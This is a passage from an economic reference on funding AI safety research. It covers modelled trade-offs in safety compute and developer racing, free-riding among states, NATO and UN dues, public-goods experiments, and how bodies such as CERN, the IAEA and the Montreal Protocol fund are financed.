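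The Alignment Project funds very different approaches. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying incentive theory to controlling AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the resulting model easier to predict.

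Suppose each of 60 projects independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 45%, and with 600 equally good projects it would be 99.8%. But the extra 540 would probably be worse, and many would share the same mistaken assumptions, so a fund would learn more from ten very different approaches than from a hundred versions of one.

### Who gives up computing power for safety

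In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan asks whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power that extra safety research needs. His results come from a modelled scenario and are not measurements.

It covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing the best experts in every field. The danger at any moment is

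[*h* + *k* × (speed of progress)] × exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly danger from using a model of a given capability, *k* is the danger from each further step in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. When a developer gives safety research 5% of its computing power, a year of research cuts all later danger to 36% of what it would have been, and giving it 10% cuts the danger to 29%. Doubling the share helps no more than this because Gan assumes that half of what researchers learn needs no dedicated computing and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power.

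When customers give up 11.5% of their services, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, but only if most of the extra safety research comes early. The developer gives safety more than a third of its computing power at the start and less later. If it instead gave safety a constant share of about 15%, customers would give up just as much, but the chance would fall only to 58%. Early research helps more because its results reduce all later danger. In this scenario, a fund that pays out slowly loses much of the benefit.

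Whether customers or capability research should give up computing power depends partly on what happens when the 18 months end. If customers could then use all the chips that capability research no longer needed, delaying the end of that period would harm them greatly, and it would be better for them to give up some services now. If they could not use those chips, capability research should give up computing power too. It should also do so if it takes more than about 64% of a developer's computing power. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its share is above that level, although the figure of at least 73% includes free users and internal use.

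The paper also tests whether a regulator should wait until it knows how well safety research works. In most of the cases considered, committing early to a fixed division of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points. The exception is when safety research also speeds up capability research, because not knowing this in advance can raise that chance by about 6 points.

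The model cannot show how effective safety spending is, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that strict regulation would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. If that judgement is too optimistic, the model's results are too.

### The race for the market

Safety research does not remove developers' reasons to hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts three competing developers into a similar scenario. Each accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the industry's total danger, added up over the whole period, by at least

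*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate. *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the commercial leader, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves a developer's chance of becoming that leader. The first term contains *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it causes. With Gan's values, the first term is 0.75% and the second, which comes from the contest for leadership, is 7.5%. Under a common rule for all three developers, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough, because someone will lead the market however slowly they all go.

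The racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6%. If a head start no longer helped anyone to win the market, the chance would fall to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 91% of the difference in risk. If each developer first had to count all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%, and the contest would account for only 39% of the difference. The average of these two estimates of the contest's share is 65%.

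Research grants would not change this contest, and developers could respond to better safety methods by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and development continued at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But delay would be less valuable, so developers would speed up, and the chance would fall only to 66%. Even if every developer had to give a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%.

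These results are also a scenario. Gan chose *κ* so that the developers would race at the speed he had assumed, so the model does not test whether the contest is that strong. It also ignores what developers earn from customers during the race. Still, a fund should not assume that a safer method will make the world safer by the full amount measured in a laboratory.

### A fund with $10 billion

An international fund with $10 billion for 2027 would have about 90 times the total grants in the 2024 count, and perhaps two to five times what the world now spends on AI safety. It could buy the following.

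| Purchase | Approximate cost | How the cost is worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Every application to the Alignment Project's first round | $0.5 billion | 800 grants at the average size |
| Training for 5,000 doctoral students | $1.5 billion | $300,000 each, over four years |
| 2,000 more researchers for a year | $1.2 billion | An assumed salary of $300,000, doubled for other costs |
| AI agents for those researchers | $1.2 billion | $2,400 a day each |

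All of this comes to $4.4 billion, even though it includes hundreds of proposals that the Alignment Project's assessors did not shortlist. The remaining $5.6 billion would pay for three months of Anthropic's computing at the spring 2026 rate. The fund could run some large experiments with it, but could not sustain a frontier developer of its own.

The fund would also struggle to find the 2,000 researchers. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* found just over 200 people who listed AI safety as a field on their Google Scholar profiles. Many more work on the subject without using that label, and mathematicians, physicists and security engineers could move into it after some time to learn. If the fund had to spend everything by December, it would probably buy computing power whether or not it had good experiments to run. It would do better to spend perhaps $2 billion or $3 billion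 in the first year and keep the rest for projects that take longer.

Some useful purchases would be cheap. The fund could pay for the 41 shortlisted proposals that the Alignment Project turned down and for independent tests of every major open-weight model. It could also build secure facilities for testing closed models and help developers with weak security guard their models against theft.

But a research fund with $10 billion could not force a company to open its best model to outsiders or adopt a method that made its product slower. It could delay development only by paying developers to stop, and they would want compensation for the market they might lose. Governments can require some of these things by law.

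The money could still be well spent, since by Shulman and Thornley's figures even a very small reduction in risk would repay it. Nobody has measured how much risk a given sum removes, so the fund should use part of its first budget to find out. For example, it could pay independent testers to attack the same model with and without a new safeguard, record how much longer the attacks took with it, and check a year later how many developers had adopted the safeguard. The results would help the fund decide which projects deserved more money, though they would not give the chance of a catastrophe.

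## Why states acting separately pay too little

In the 23-country example, the right level of spending on AI safety research is $100 billion. If each country decides for itself, the total is $40 billion, and one country pays all of it.

A country acting alone ignores what others gain from its spending. It pays for another dollar of research only if its own marginal benefit is at least a dollar:

*b*ᵢ/*G* ≥ 1

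The largest country has *b* = 40, so it keeps paying until total spending *G* reaches $40 billion. At that point, the next dollar is worth 75 cents to the second-largest country, 25 cents to the third and 2.5 cents to each small one, so none of them pays anything. That dollar would be worth $2.50 to the world. Spending another $60 billion would produce roughly $92 billion in benefits, so stopping at $40 billion costs the world about $32 billion.

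The second-largest country would spend $30 billion on AI safety research if no other country paid, but it already gets $40 billion of it for free.

Generosity would not help in this example. If the second-largest country gave $10 billion out of a sense of duty, the largest would cut its own spending to $30 billion, since that would be enough to reach the total it wants. A voluntary fund would likewise only replace the largest country's spending until the other countries had put more than $40 billion into it.

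### The same reasoning with Jones's figures

Jones did not work out what separate states would do, so the calculation here is this reference's own. In his model, the first dollar of mitigation is worth spending if

−*T* ln(1 − *ξ*) × willingness to pay > 1

In the baseline, *T* is ten years, *ξ* (the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove) is 50%, and willingness to pay is 0.6 of a year's GDP. The first dollar spent then brings about $4.20 in benefits (6.93 × 0.6).

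Suppose that *ξ* describes the effect of spending a year of world GDP, that other states spend nothing, and that people everywhere value their lives at the same multiple of their income. A state's own citizens then receive a share of the benefits equal to the state's share of world GDP. If a state has a tenth of world GDP and counts only its own citizens, the first dollar it spends brings it 42 cents of benefit, so it spends nothing. A state needs about 24% of world GDP before it starts spending.

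If states act separately, the United States, with about a quarter of world GDP, is barely large enough to spend anything on AI safety. It would spend roughly 1% of its own GDP, or about 0.3% of world GDP, and every other state would spend nothing. On the same assumptions, the socially right level is 15.8% of world GDP.

The 24% threshold moves a good deal when the inputs change.

| Assumption | Value of the first dollar to the world | Share of world GDP a state needs before it pays |
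|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $4.20 | 24% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | $2.10 | 48% |
| Risk of 2% | $8.30 | 12% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | $1.30 | 75% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | $9.70 | 10% |
| One future generation counted | $12.50 | 8% |

How *ξ* is interpreted matters even more. If spending a year of *American* GDP would remove half of the removable risk, the United States would spend 15.8% of its GDP on its own. That is about 4% of world GDP, roughly two-fifths of the 9.5% that would then be right for the world. A state two-thirds as large would still pay nothing, because after the American spending, its first dollar would bring it only about 94 cents in benefits.

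If the first few projects are much better than Jones's formula allows, even a small country might pay for them. In the 23-country example, a small country would spend $1 billion if no other country spent anything.

On either reading of *ξ*, Jones's baseline implies that the United States should spend about $300 billion a year or more in its own interest. That is around a hundred times what the whole world seems to spend now. Free-riding cannot explain a gap that large, so either Jones's inputs are too high or governments have other reasons for not paying.

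### What allies pay for defence

Economists have looked for free-riding mainly in military alliances, because deterring an attack on one member also protects the others. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Once Big Atlantis has bought as much defence as it wants, Little Atlantis has no reason to buy any, although it would have paid for some alone. Olson and Zeckhauser expected the effect to be milder in practice, because an ally that gets free defence is in effect richer and will spend part of the gain on more defence.

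If they were right, larger members of NATO should spend a larger share of their income on defence. Among 14 members in 1964, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. The United States spent 9% of its national product and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy but spending of 7.7%, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO.

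Olson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in the UN. Among 97 members in 1961, larger economies tended to pay a larger share of their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.40.

NATO members shared the cost of pipelines, supply depots and other common infrastructure by negotiated percentages, so each paid part of every additional dollar. In the 1960 figures, the United States had 63% of the members' combined national income and accounted for 74% of their military spending, but it paid only 37% of the infrastructure costs. This supports the theory's prediction that countries have less reason to hold back when they share the cost of each extra dollar. The smaller members had another motive, since the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries.

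Later research gives more support to the claim that allies free-ride than to the claim that the smallest do it most. In *Free-Riding in Alliances*, Plümper and Neumayer argue that the United States has military interests all over the world, so it would outspend Denmark even if Denmark paid its full share. They therefore studied growth in spending between 1956 and 1988. They called an ally a free-rider if its spending responded less than fully to growth in American spending and to any faster growth in Soviet spending. Most of the smaller allies met this definition, but the smallest did not free-ride more than the middle-sized ones.

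*A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) estimates how much allies free-ride. When all the other members permanently raise their spending by 1%, a member's own spending is an estimated 0.21% to 0.31% lower after 15 years. Suppose a member spends $50 billion, and the others raise their total from $1,000 billion to $1,010 billion. In the simplest theory, the member would cut its budget by $10 billion. By this estimate, it would cut about $0.1 billion to $0.16 billion. A fund for AI safety might therefore displace much less national spending than the 23-country example implies.

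The evidence of free-riding is even weaker outside NATO. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* reports that Josh Alley's study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 found little sign that small members free-ride. Statecraft Lab, where Alley is a researcher, suggested in 2021 that security may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or that allies bargain over who pays.

Some of NATO's smaller members now spend a larger share of GDP on defence than the United States. The Insider's *Европа стремительно наращивает оборонные бюджеты, а страны Балтии обогнали США* gives the alliance's 2026 estimates for core defence spending as 5.3% of GDP in Lithuania, 5.1% in Estonia, 4.9% in Latvia and 3.2% in the United States. European members and Canada together are spending about 70% more than in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The American government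 has also pressed them to pay more. The United States still pays more than its share, though by less than in 1960. Airforce Technology's *Nato allies increase defence spending by 20% for 2025* (2026) reports that the country accounted for 52% of the allies' combined GDP and 60% of their defence spending.

States will evidently pay a great deal when a danger is close and their money protects them first. A Lithuanian brigade stationed in Lithuania, for example, defends Lithuania before it defends Portugal. Published alignment research gives the country that funded it no such advantage, so it is closer to a pure public good than an army is. That could make free-riding on AI safety research worse than free-riding in NATO.

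### Experiments with a shared catastrophe

In a laboratory, researchers can set the costs and benefits themselves. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed an often reused game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six people receive €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reaches €120, all the players keep whatever money they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the risk was 90%.

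Some of these failures made financial sense. Reaching the target costs each player €20 on average and leaves them with €20. If nobody pays and the risk is 90%, each player can expect to keep only €4, so the group loses by failing to cooperate. But if the risk is 10%, each can expect to keep €36, so the group is better off ignoring the target. A government that thinks the risk from AI is small may believe it would also do better by not paying.

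Nobody knows how much safety research would be enough. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how much this kind of uncertainty matters. The experiment divided 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each, and each chip bought paid 5 cents to every member of the group. In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

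When the players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it. Ten of the 20 groups didn't know how large the loss would be, and all ten still succeeded. The two groups that failed did so because one player in each bought far fewer chips than promised.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. In 16 of 20 groups the players bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and in the other four it was at least 80% likely. On average the 20 groups proposed about 167 chips, pledged about 157 and bought fewer than 80.

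The players' incentives explain most of the difference. With a known threshold of 150, if the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by buying 15 chips for €6. With a threshold known only to lie between 100 and 200, each chip above the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the usual 5 cents, but the cheap chips are gone by then and the next one costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they should buy it, but no single player has reason to.

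*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) summarises a later experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges. No group avoided the loss when the range was 20 or 30 chips wide, but four of ten did when it was 10 wide. The same arithmetic fits these results. An expensive chip is worth €0.80 to its buyer when the range is 20 wide and €1.55 when it is 10 wide, so it is worth more than it costs only in the narrower range.

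Hurlstone and colleagues ran their own version with 240 people in groups of six, who played for ten rounds. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached it, but only 30% gave that much when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and 70% of these gave at least $120. With only ten groups in each condition, that improvement could be due to chance. Groups facing the widest range still gave $101 on average, while the theory, which assumes pure self-interest, predicts about $11.

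AI safety is more like the uncertain versions of these experiments, and perhaps no amount of research can guarantee safety. Better tests of dangerous abilities could narrow the uncertainty, but groups in the experiments did not do much better until the uncertainty was very narrow.

Students' choices may be a poor guide to what governments would do. The students played for small sums of their own money and accepted the odds the experimenters gave them, whereas governments spend taxpayers' money and disagree about the odds. Governments also deal with one another for decades, which could make cooperation easier, because other states may later punish one that breaks a promise. Still, Barrett and Dannenberg saw a parallel in the climate negotiations of 2009, when countries agreed to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged too little to achieve it.

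Some experiments are closer to international politics. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another study, with rich and poor players, in which groups avoided the catastrophe more often when the rich could pledge to make up for having paid less earlier.

But in most of these games, the players are equals and none can reach the target alone. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, each student could buy at most 20 of the 150 chips needed. So the results are weak evidence of what a state as large as the United States would do.

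### Reasons other than free-riding

Rivalry can stop a state from paying for safety even if no one else would benefit from its spending. Suppose two states are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Whoever deploys it first has a 90% chance of winning an enormous prize and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. If one state is sure that the other will deploy anyway, it faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it waits, and waiting gives the other state the chance of the prize. The harm from a catastrophe therefore does not affect its decision, however large that harm is.

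This is the central result of Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Tan models when states deploy AGI, not how much they spend on research, but a state in such a race would also avoid safety work that slowed it down. It might not want to publish its findings either, since its rival could use them.

The result depends on each state expecting the other to go ahead. Tan models a race already under way, but cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the choice before a race begins. In that model, both states can do best by holding back if the expected harm is greater than the advantage of being first and each expects the other to hold back too. Which model applies to the United States and China depends on what each believes about the other, and a way to verify restraint could change those beliefs.

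Some governments may not believe in the danger. If the risk in Jones's baseline were 0.1% instead of 1%, the first dollar of mitigation would be worth about 42 cents to the whole world. A government that accepted the 0.1% figure would pay nothing even if it cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens. A better way of sharing costs would not persuade it to pay, though stronger evidence of the risk might.

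Governments also usually face an election within four or five years, while the benefits of research may take ten. If a government discounted those benefits by 10% a year instead of Jones's 1%, the first dollar would be worth about $1.60 to the world instead of $4.20, and a state would need 62% of world GDP, more than any state has, before it paid anything. Voters may also punish a minister who agrees to pay more than other countries do.

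Finally, governments may hope that companies will pay. This is partly reasonable, because developers profit from the technology, create much of its risk, and already seem to spend more on safety than governments do. A law requiring them to fund more research would cost the treasury little. But without such a law, companies will still neglect harm to people who are not their customers. In the 23-country example, if companies contributed $10 billion, the largest country would cut its spending from $40 billion to $30 billion, and the total would not rise.

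### Could one or two large states pay for most of it?

If one state values AI safety research much more than the others do, it may pay for nearly all of it. Olson and Zeckhauser allow for the same possibility in military alliances, where the alliance then has exactly as much defence as its most eager member would have bought alone. That is less than the right amount but may still be a lot.

The United States is the obvious candidate to act alone. Shulman and Thornley's set of programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI risks passed a cost-benefit test that counted only benefits to Americans. In the more favourable version of the calculation with Jones's figures, the United States would spend about two-fifths of the socially right amount. It would not need a treaty, and it could start sooner than an international body.

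An agreement between two large states could achieve more. In the 23-country example, the largest country would spend $40 billion alone, but the two largest together would want to spend $70 billion. Both would be better off if the largest paid $58 billion of that and the second-largest paid $12 billion. The largest would pay $18 billion more than it would alone and gain about $22 billion in extra benefits, while the second-largest would gain about $17 billion for its $12 billion.

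If the third country joined them, the three would want to spend $80 billion. That would recover about $29 billion of the $32 billion the world loses when spending stops at $40 billion. Adding all twenty small countries would raise spending to $100 billion but increase the world's net gain by only about $2 billion. The small countries' money therefore hardly matters in this example, though their support might matter for other reasons. This result depends on the three largest countries having 80% of the benefits. If the benefits were spread more evenly, more countries would have to join.

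Large states may also be more willing to act once they expect others to. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* argues that if a climate threshold is known, a large emitter such as China or the United States gains by cutting its emissions when it is confident that enough others will too. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that this is much less likely when nobody knows where the threshold is.

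A large state would find it hard to make the others contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that it cannot convincingly threaten to stop paying, because it would lose more than anyone else if it did. A small state loses little by refusing, and may gain a great deal if the large one gives in. The United States has complained about free-riders in NATO for decades, and it could do the same over AI safety while still finding it worthwhile to pay.

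A state that funds safety research on its own also chooses what gets studied. It has little reason to test models in languages that few of its citizens speak, and it can keep useful results secret. Its rivals may not trust its methods for verifying an agreement. Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers that decide separately could intensify the race and undo part of the benefit.

So far, the United States does not appear to intend to pay for most of the world's AI safety research. The early budget of its AI safety institute was about a hundredth of the yearly sum for AI in Shulman and Thornley's proposal. Even if a future government spent far more, its successor could stop doing so.

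## How international bodies raise money, and how much they get

States that pay too little on their own might pay more through a common body that bills all of them. The UN has billed its members since 1945. Its regular budget, $3.45 billion for 2026, covers staff, meetings and political work, while peacekeeping and most aid are funded separately.

### How the UN bills its members

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among the members. According to the Congressional Research Service, a country accepts a legal obligation to pay when it joins. It therefore owes its share even of a budget it opposes. In practice, the Assembly tries to adopt budgets by consensus, which gives the largest payers far more influence than their single votes would.

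Every three years the Assembly sets the percentage of the budget each member owes, known as the scale of assessments. The calculation starts with each country's share of world income and lowers it for countries with heavy foreign debts or low incomes per person. The other members make up the difference. No member owes more than 22% or less than 0.001%. According to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), the United States owes 22% for 2026, China 20% and Japan 6.9%. The American share comes to about $760 million, while a country on the minimum owes about $35,000.

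These shares change with the relative size of countries' economies. Five years earlier, the Congressional Research Service (2021) put China's share at 12% and Japan's at 8.5%. If a body for AI safety used the same scale, its members would not have to renegotiate who pays whenever one economy overtook another.

UN members have 30 days to pay their dues. In 2026 only 55 paid in full within that time, though 141 had paid in full by the end of September, according to Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

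Peacekeeping has its own budget, $5.4 billion for the year to June 2026, and its own scale of contributions, under which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay extra. The American share is 26.15%, but since 1994 American law has capped the country's payments at 25%, and the UN cannot make Congress lift the cap. The difference is only about $62 million a year at the current budget, but the Congressional Research Service reports that it has added up to more than $1 billion in unpaid dues over the decades.

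A member that owes at least two years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. Venezuela lost its vote while owing $38 million, according to the Associated Press' *UN is waiting to see how much the US intends to pay* (2026). At the time, the United States owed the regular budget nearly 60 times as much but kept its vote, because the limit depends on the size of a country's dues. A government that is almost two years behind can keep its vote indefinitely by paying about one year's dues each year.

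Until 2026, another rule made every shortfall worse. Suppose the Assembly approved a budget of $100 million but members paid only $80 million, so the UN spent only $80 million. The UN then had to credit the unspent $20 million, which it had never received, against its members' next bills, including those of members who had not paid. If the next budget was also $100 million, the UN could collect at most $80 million in new money.

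On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed this rule for a four-year trial. The UN will now return unspent money only when it has the cash, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that under the old rule it would have given up $420 million of its regular budget in January 2027 and $900 million of peacekeeping money in July 2027. In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), he says the change helps the UN keep going, but that its finances will be fixed only if members pay in full.

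### When the largest payer stops

The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025, Yeo (2026) told a US House committee. The UN collected 76.7% of that year's dues, and the unpaid American share of 22% accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. In October 2025 the UN had to start cutting its peacekeeping personnel by a quarter.

The Assembly then approved a smaller budget for 2026, with almost 19% fewer posts. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) describes the budget as a 15% cut. But *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, from the Canadian research institute IISD, puts the difference from 2025 at $270 million, or about 7%.

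In February 2026 the United States owed $2.196 billion to the UN's regular budget, and it paid $160 million that month. By July Ramanathan expected the UN to run out of cash for its regular budget at the end of August. In August the American government told Congress it would pay another $850 million, according to the Associated Press' *US to pay $850 million of $5 billion owed to United Nations* (2026). Most of it arrived in September, with $725 million for the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*. The payment removed the risk that the United States would lose its vote in 2027.

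China had paid its $641 million two weeks earlier. Together, the two countries' September payments to the regular budget equalled two-fifths of the year's budget and came about seven months late. On 30 September the United States still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, a total of $4.26 billion, which is more than the entire regular budget.

Infobae's *Marco Rubio pidió una reforma de la ONU y cuestionó el gasto* (2026) reports that an American official made further payments conditional on continued reform of the UN. Secretary of State Marco Rubio calls the organization wasteful and oversized. The General Assembly must approve the UN's 2027 budget by the end of December, and Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed $3.3 billion.

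A large payer can use its debts to bargain for a smaller bill, as the United States has done before. In the late 1990s it also owed large arrears and was close to losing its vote. Congress agreed to pay in return for reforms, and the American share of the regular budget fell from 25% to 22%.

Specialised agencies bill their members separately but also have trouble collecting dues. According to El Financiero's *Organización Internacional del Trabajo ‘ventila’ a EU y le exige liquidar adeudos* (2026), the United States last paid its dues to the International Labour Organization in 2023. It now owes about €280 million, 70% of all the agency's unpaid dues. The agency has approved cutting 120 posts, and its staff union fears the number could reach 600. The agency has also left vacant a deputy director's post that by custom goes to an American. The United States still takes part in the agency's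 governing body.

Missed payments would be a particular problem for a research body that depended on such dues, because research takes years. If the body promised $1 billion a year in grants and a member with a 22% share stopped paying, it would have to find $220 million a year elsewhere or break its promises. A laboratory that loses its grant halfway through an experiment may have nothing to publish, and if the money arrives late, its researchers may already have left.

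### Six bodies that finance shared risks or shared science

Other international bodies use different rules. The table gives rounded figures from the mid-2020s for six of them.

| Body | Who pays | Money a year | Stated need |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | All members, by a scale based on the UN's, plus voluntary payments | A little over €400 million in dues | No comparable estimate |
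| CERN | Members, in proportion to national income | About 1.2 billion Swiss francs | About 15 billion francs in total for its proposed next collider |
| Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund | Developed countries, by shares based on the UN scale | About $320 million (2024–2026) | $410–564 million a year (2027–2029) |
| Global Environment Facility | Donor countries, by voluntary pledges every four years | About $1.3 billion (2022–2026) | $700 billion a year for biodiversity alone, from all sources |
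| Pandemic Fund | Governments and charities, by voluntary pledges | About $440 million in grants (2023–2024) | $10.5 billion a year in extra international money, from all channels |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Governments, by voluntary payments | Under 10 million francs | Its own small budget |

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not secretly making weapons. Governments have financed it since 1957, even during the worst years of the Cold War, because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Its job is technical and well defined, and every member owes a share of the cost. But from the mid-1980s to 2003, members refused to let the budget grow faster than inflation, even though the agency had more nuclear material to inspect. It still relies heavily on voluntary contributions to help countries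 protect nuclear material from theft.

The agency also has a voluntary fund for helping poorer members use nuclear technology, for instance in hospitals. It suggests how much each member should give towards the fund's target, and in most years members have together paid about 90% of the target or more. Suggesting a fair share can evidently make voluntary funding more dependable, at least for a fund of roughly €90 million a year.

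CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, raises about three times as much in dues from only about 25 members. Ho and colleagues took it as one model for an AI Safety Project. CERN's discoveries are public goods, since physicists anywhere can read them. But members also get benefits that outsiders do not, including contracts for their companies, jobs and training for their scientists, and a vote on what to build. A body for AI safety could attract members in a similar way if it ran large computing facilities.

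Even CERN has had trouble funding its colliders. In 1996, two years after approving the Large Hadron Collider, its members reduced their contributions, and the laboratory had to borrow to finish the machine. The collider's proposed successor would cost about 12 years of members' contributions, so CERN is looking for outside money as well.

Voluntary funds have fallen further short of their stated needs. The Global Environment Facility pays for projects that help poorer countries carry out environmental treaties. In 2022, 29 countries pledged it a record $5.33 billion over four years. But governments and researchers estimate that biodiversity funding falls short by $700 billion a year, more than 500 times the facility's annual income, which must also cover other environmental problems. Nobody expects the facility to fill this gap alone, since the estimate includes domestic spending, private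 money and changes to harmful subsidies.

The Pandemic Fund should have been easier to finance, because governments set it up at the World Bank in 2022, when Covid-19 had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. The World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated that countries needed an additional $10.5 billion a year in international funding to prepare for the next pandemic. In its first two rounds, in 2023 and 2024, the fund awarded about $885 million in grants, or about 4% of the estimated need for those two years. Money through other channels narrows the gap, but even a recent disaster did not persuade governments to fill the fund. This suggests that a serious AI accident could lead governments to contribute to an AI safety fund, as its supporters sometimes hope, but that the contributions could still be far too small.

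The IPCC, which assesses research on climate change, needs very little money because the scientists who write its reports are unpaid. When the United States stopped contributing in 2017, other governments gave enough to keep the panel going, since the American contribution was only about $2 million a year. The United States decided in January 2026 to leave the panel altogether, but the small size of its contribution should help the panel survive. The $760 million that the United States owes the UN is much harder to replace.

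Assessed dues are more dependable than pledges, unless a large member refuses to pay. The IAEA and CERN have received some income from nearly every member for decades, while voluntary funds have to persuade their donors again every few years. But governments also tightly control budgets they are obliged to finance, because they have a reason to keep the total low if they expect to be bound by it.

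### Has any body received the right amount?

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has the best claim. It pays developing countries the extra cost of giving up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since a 2016 amendment, it also covers the extra cost of using less of the gases called HFCs, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. Every three years, the treaty's members ask a panel of technical experts to estimate what the next three years will cost, then negotiate how much to put into the fund.

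Experts estimated that the fund needed about $1 billion for 2024–2026, IISD reports. Countries agreed on $965 million, about 96% of that amount and the largest replenishment in the fund's history. The money has supported a treaty under which countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer is recovering, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

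Several features of the problem helped. The treaty lists the chemicals, so experts can find the factories that use them and work out the cost of converting each one. Companies had substitutes to sell. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join. Scientists can check members' compliance by measuring the gases in the air. Their measurements of one gas, HFC-23, do not match the emissions that countries report, so governments are now looking for better ways to monitor it. There is no equivalent physical measurement of whether a developer's AI models have become safer.

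But the experts estimate the cost of meeting targets that governments have already accepted, not the socially right level of funding. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they were told to use a "compliance-based methodology" for the latest estimate. They do not ask whether tougher targets would be worth the money.

For example, suppose that meeting the targets means converting 1,000 factories at $1 million each. The experts would report a need of $1 billion. If converting another 200 would cost $200 million and prevent $500 million of damage, those factories should also be converted under the Samuelson condition. But the estimate would leave them out, so a fund that received the full $1 billion would still be too small.

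Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues (2023) argued in *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* that a more ambitious replenishment would bring large climate benefits at low cost. If they were right, countries agreed in 2023 to pay less than the socially right level.

The next round looks worse. The experts estimated that the fund will need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). Even the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, recommended only a sum comparable to the previous $965 million. In November 2026 EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that the countries had agreed on $695 million. This could be a misprint of $965 million, which has the same digits. The fund will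 get between 41% and 57% of the estimated requirement if the reported figure is correct, or between 57% and 78% if the countries agreed on $965 million again.

The strongest candidate's funding came close to an independent estimate of its needs in 2023 and has probably fallen well short of the next one. Neither estimate measured the socially right level of funding, and no other body in the table comes closer to that level. CERN's members may well spend about the right amount on particle physics, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that amount.

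The fund's method could still be useful for AI. Governments could agree that independent testers should examine every major open-weight model, and then ask experts what that would cost, even though they might never agree on the value of preventing extinction. This would produce a budget for a specific task, which governments have often funded. The budget would leave out exploratory research, because nobody can list its tasks in advance.

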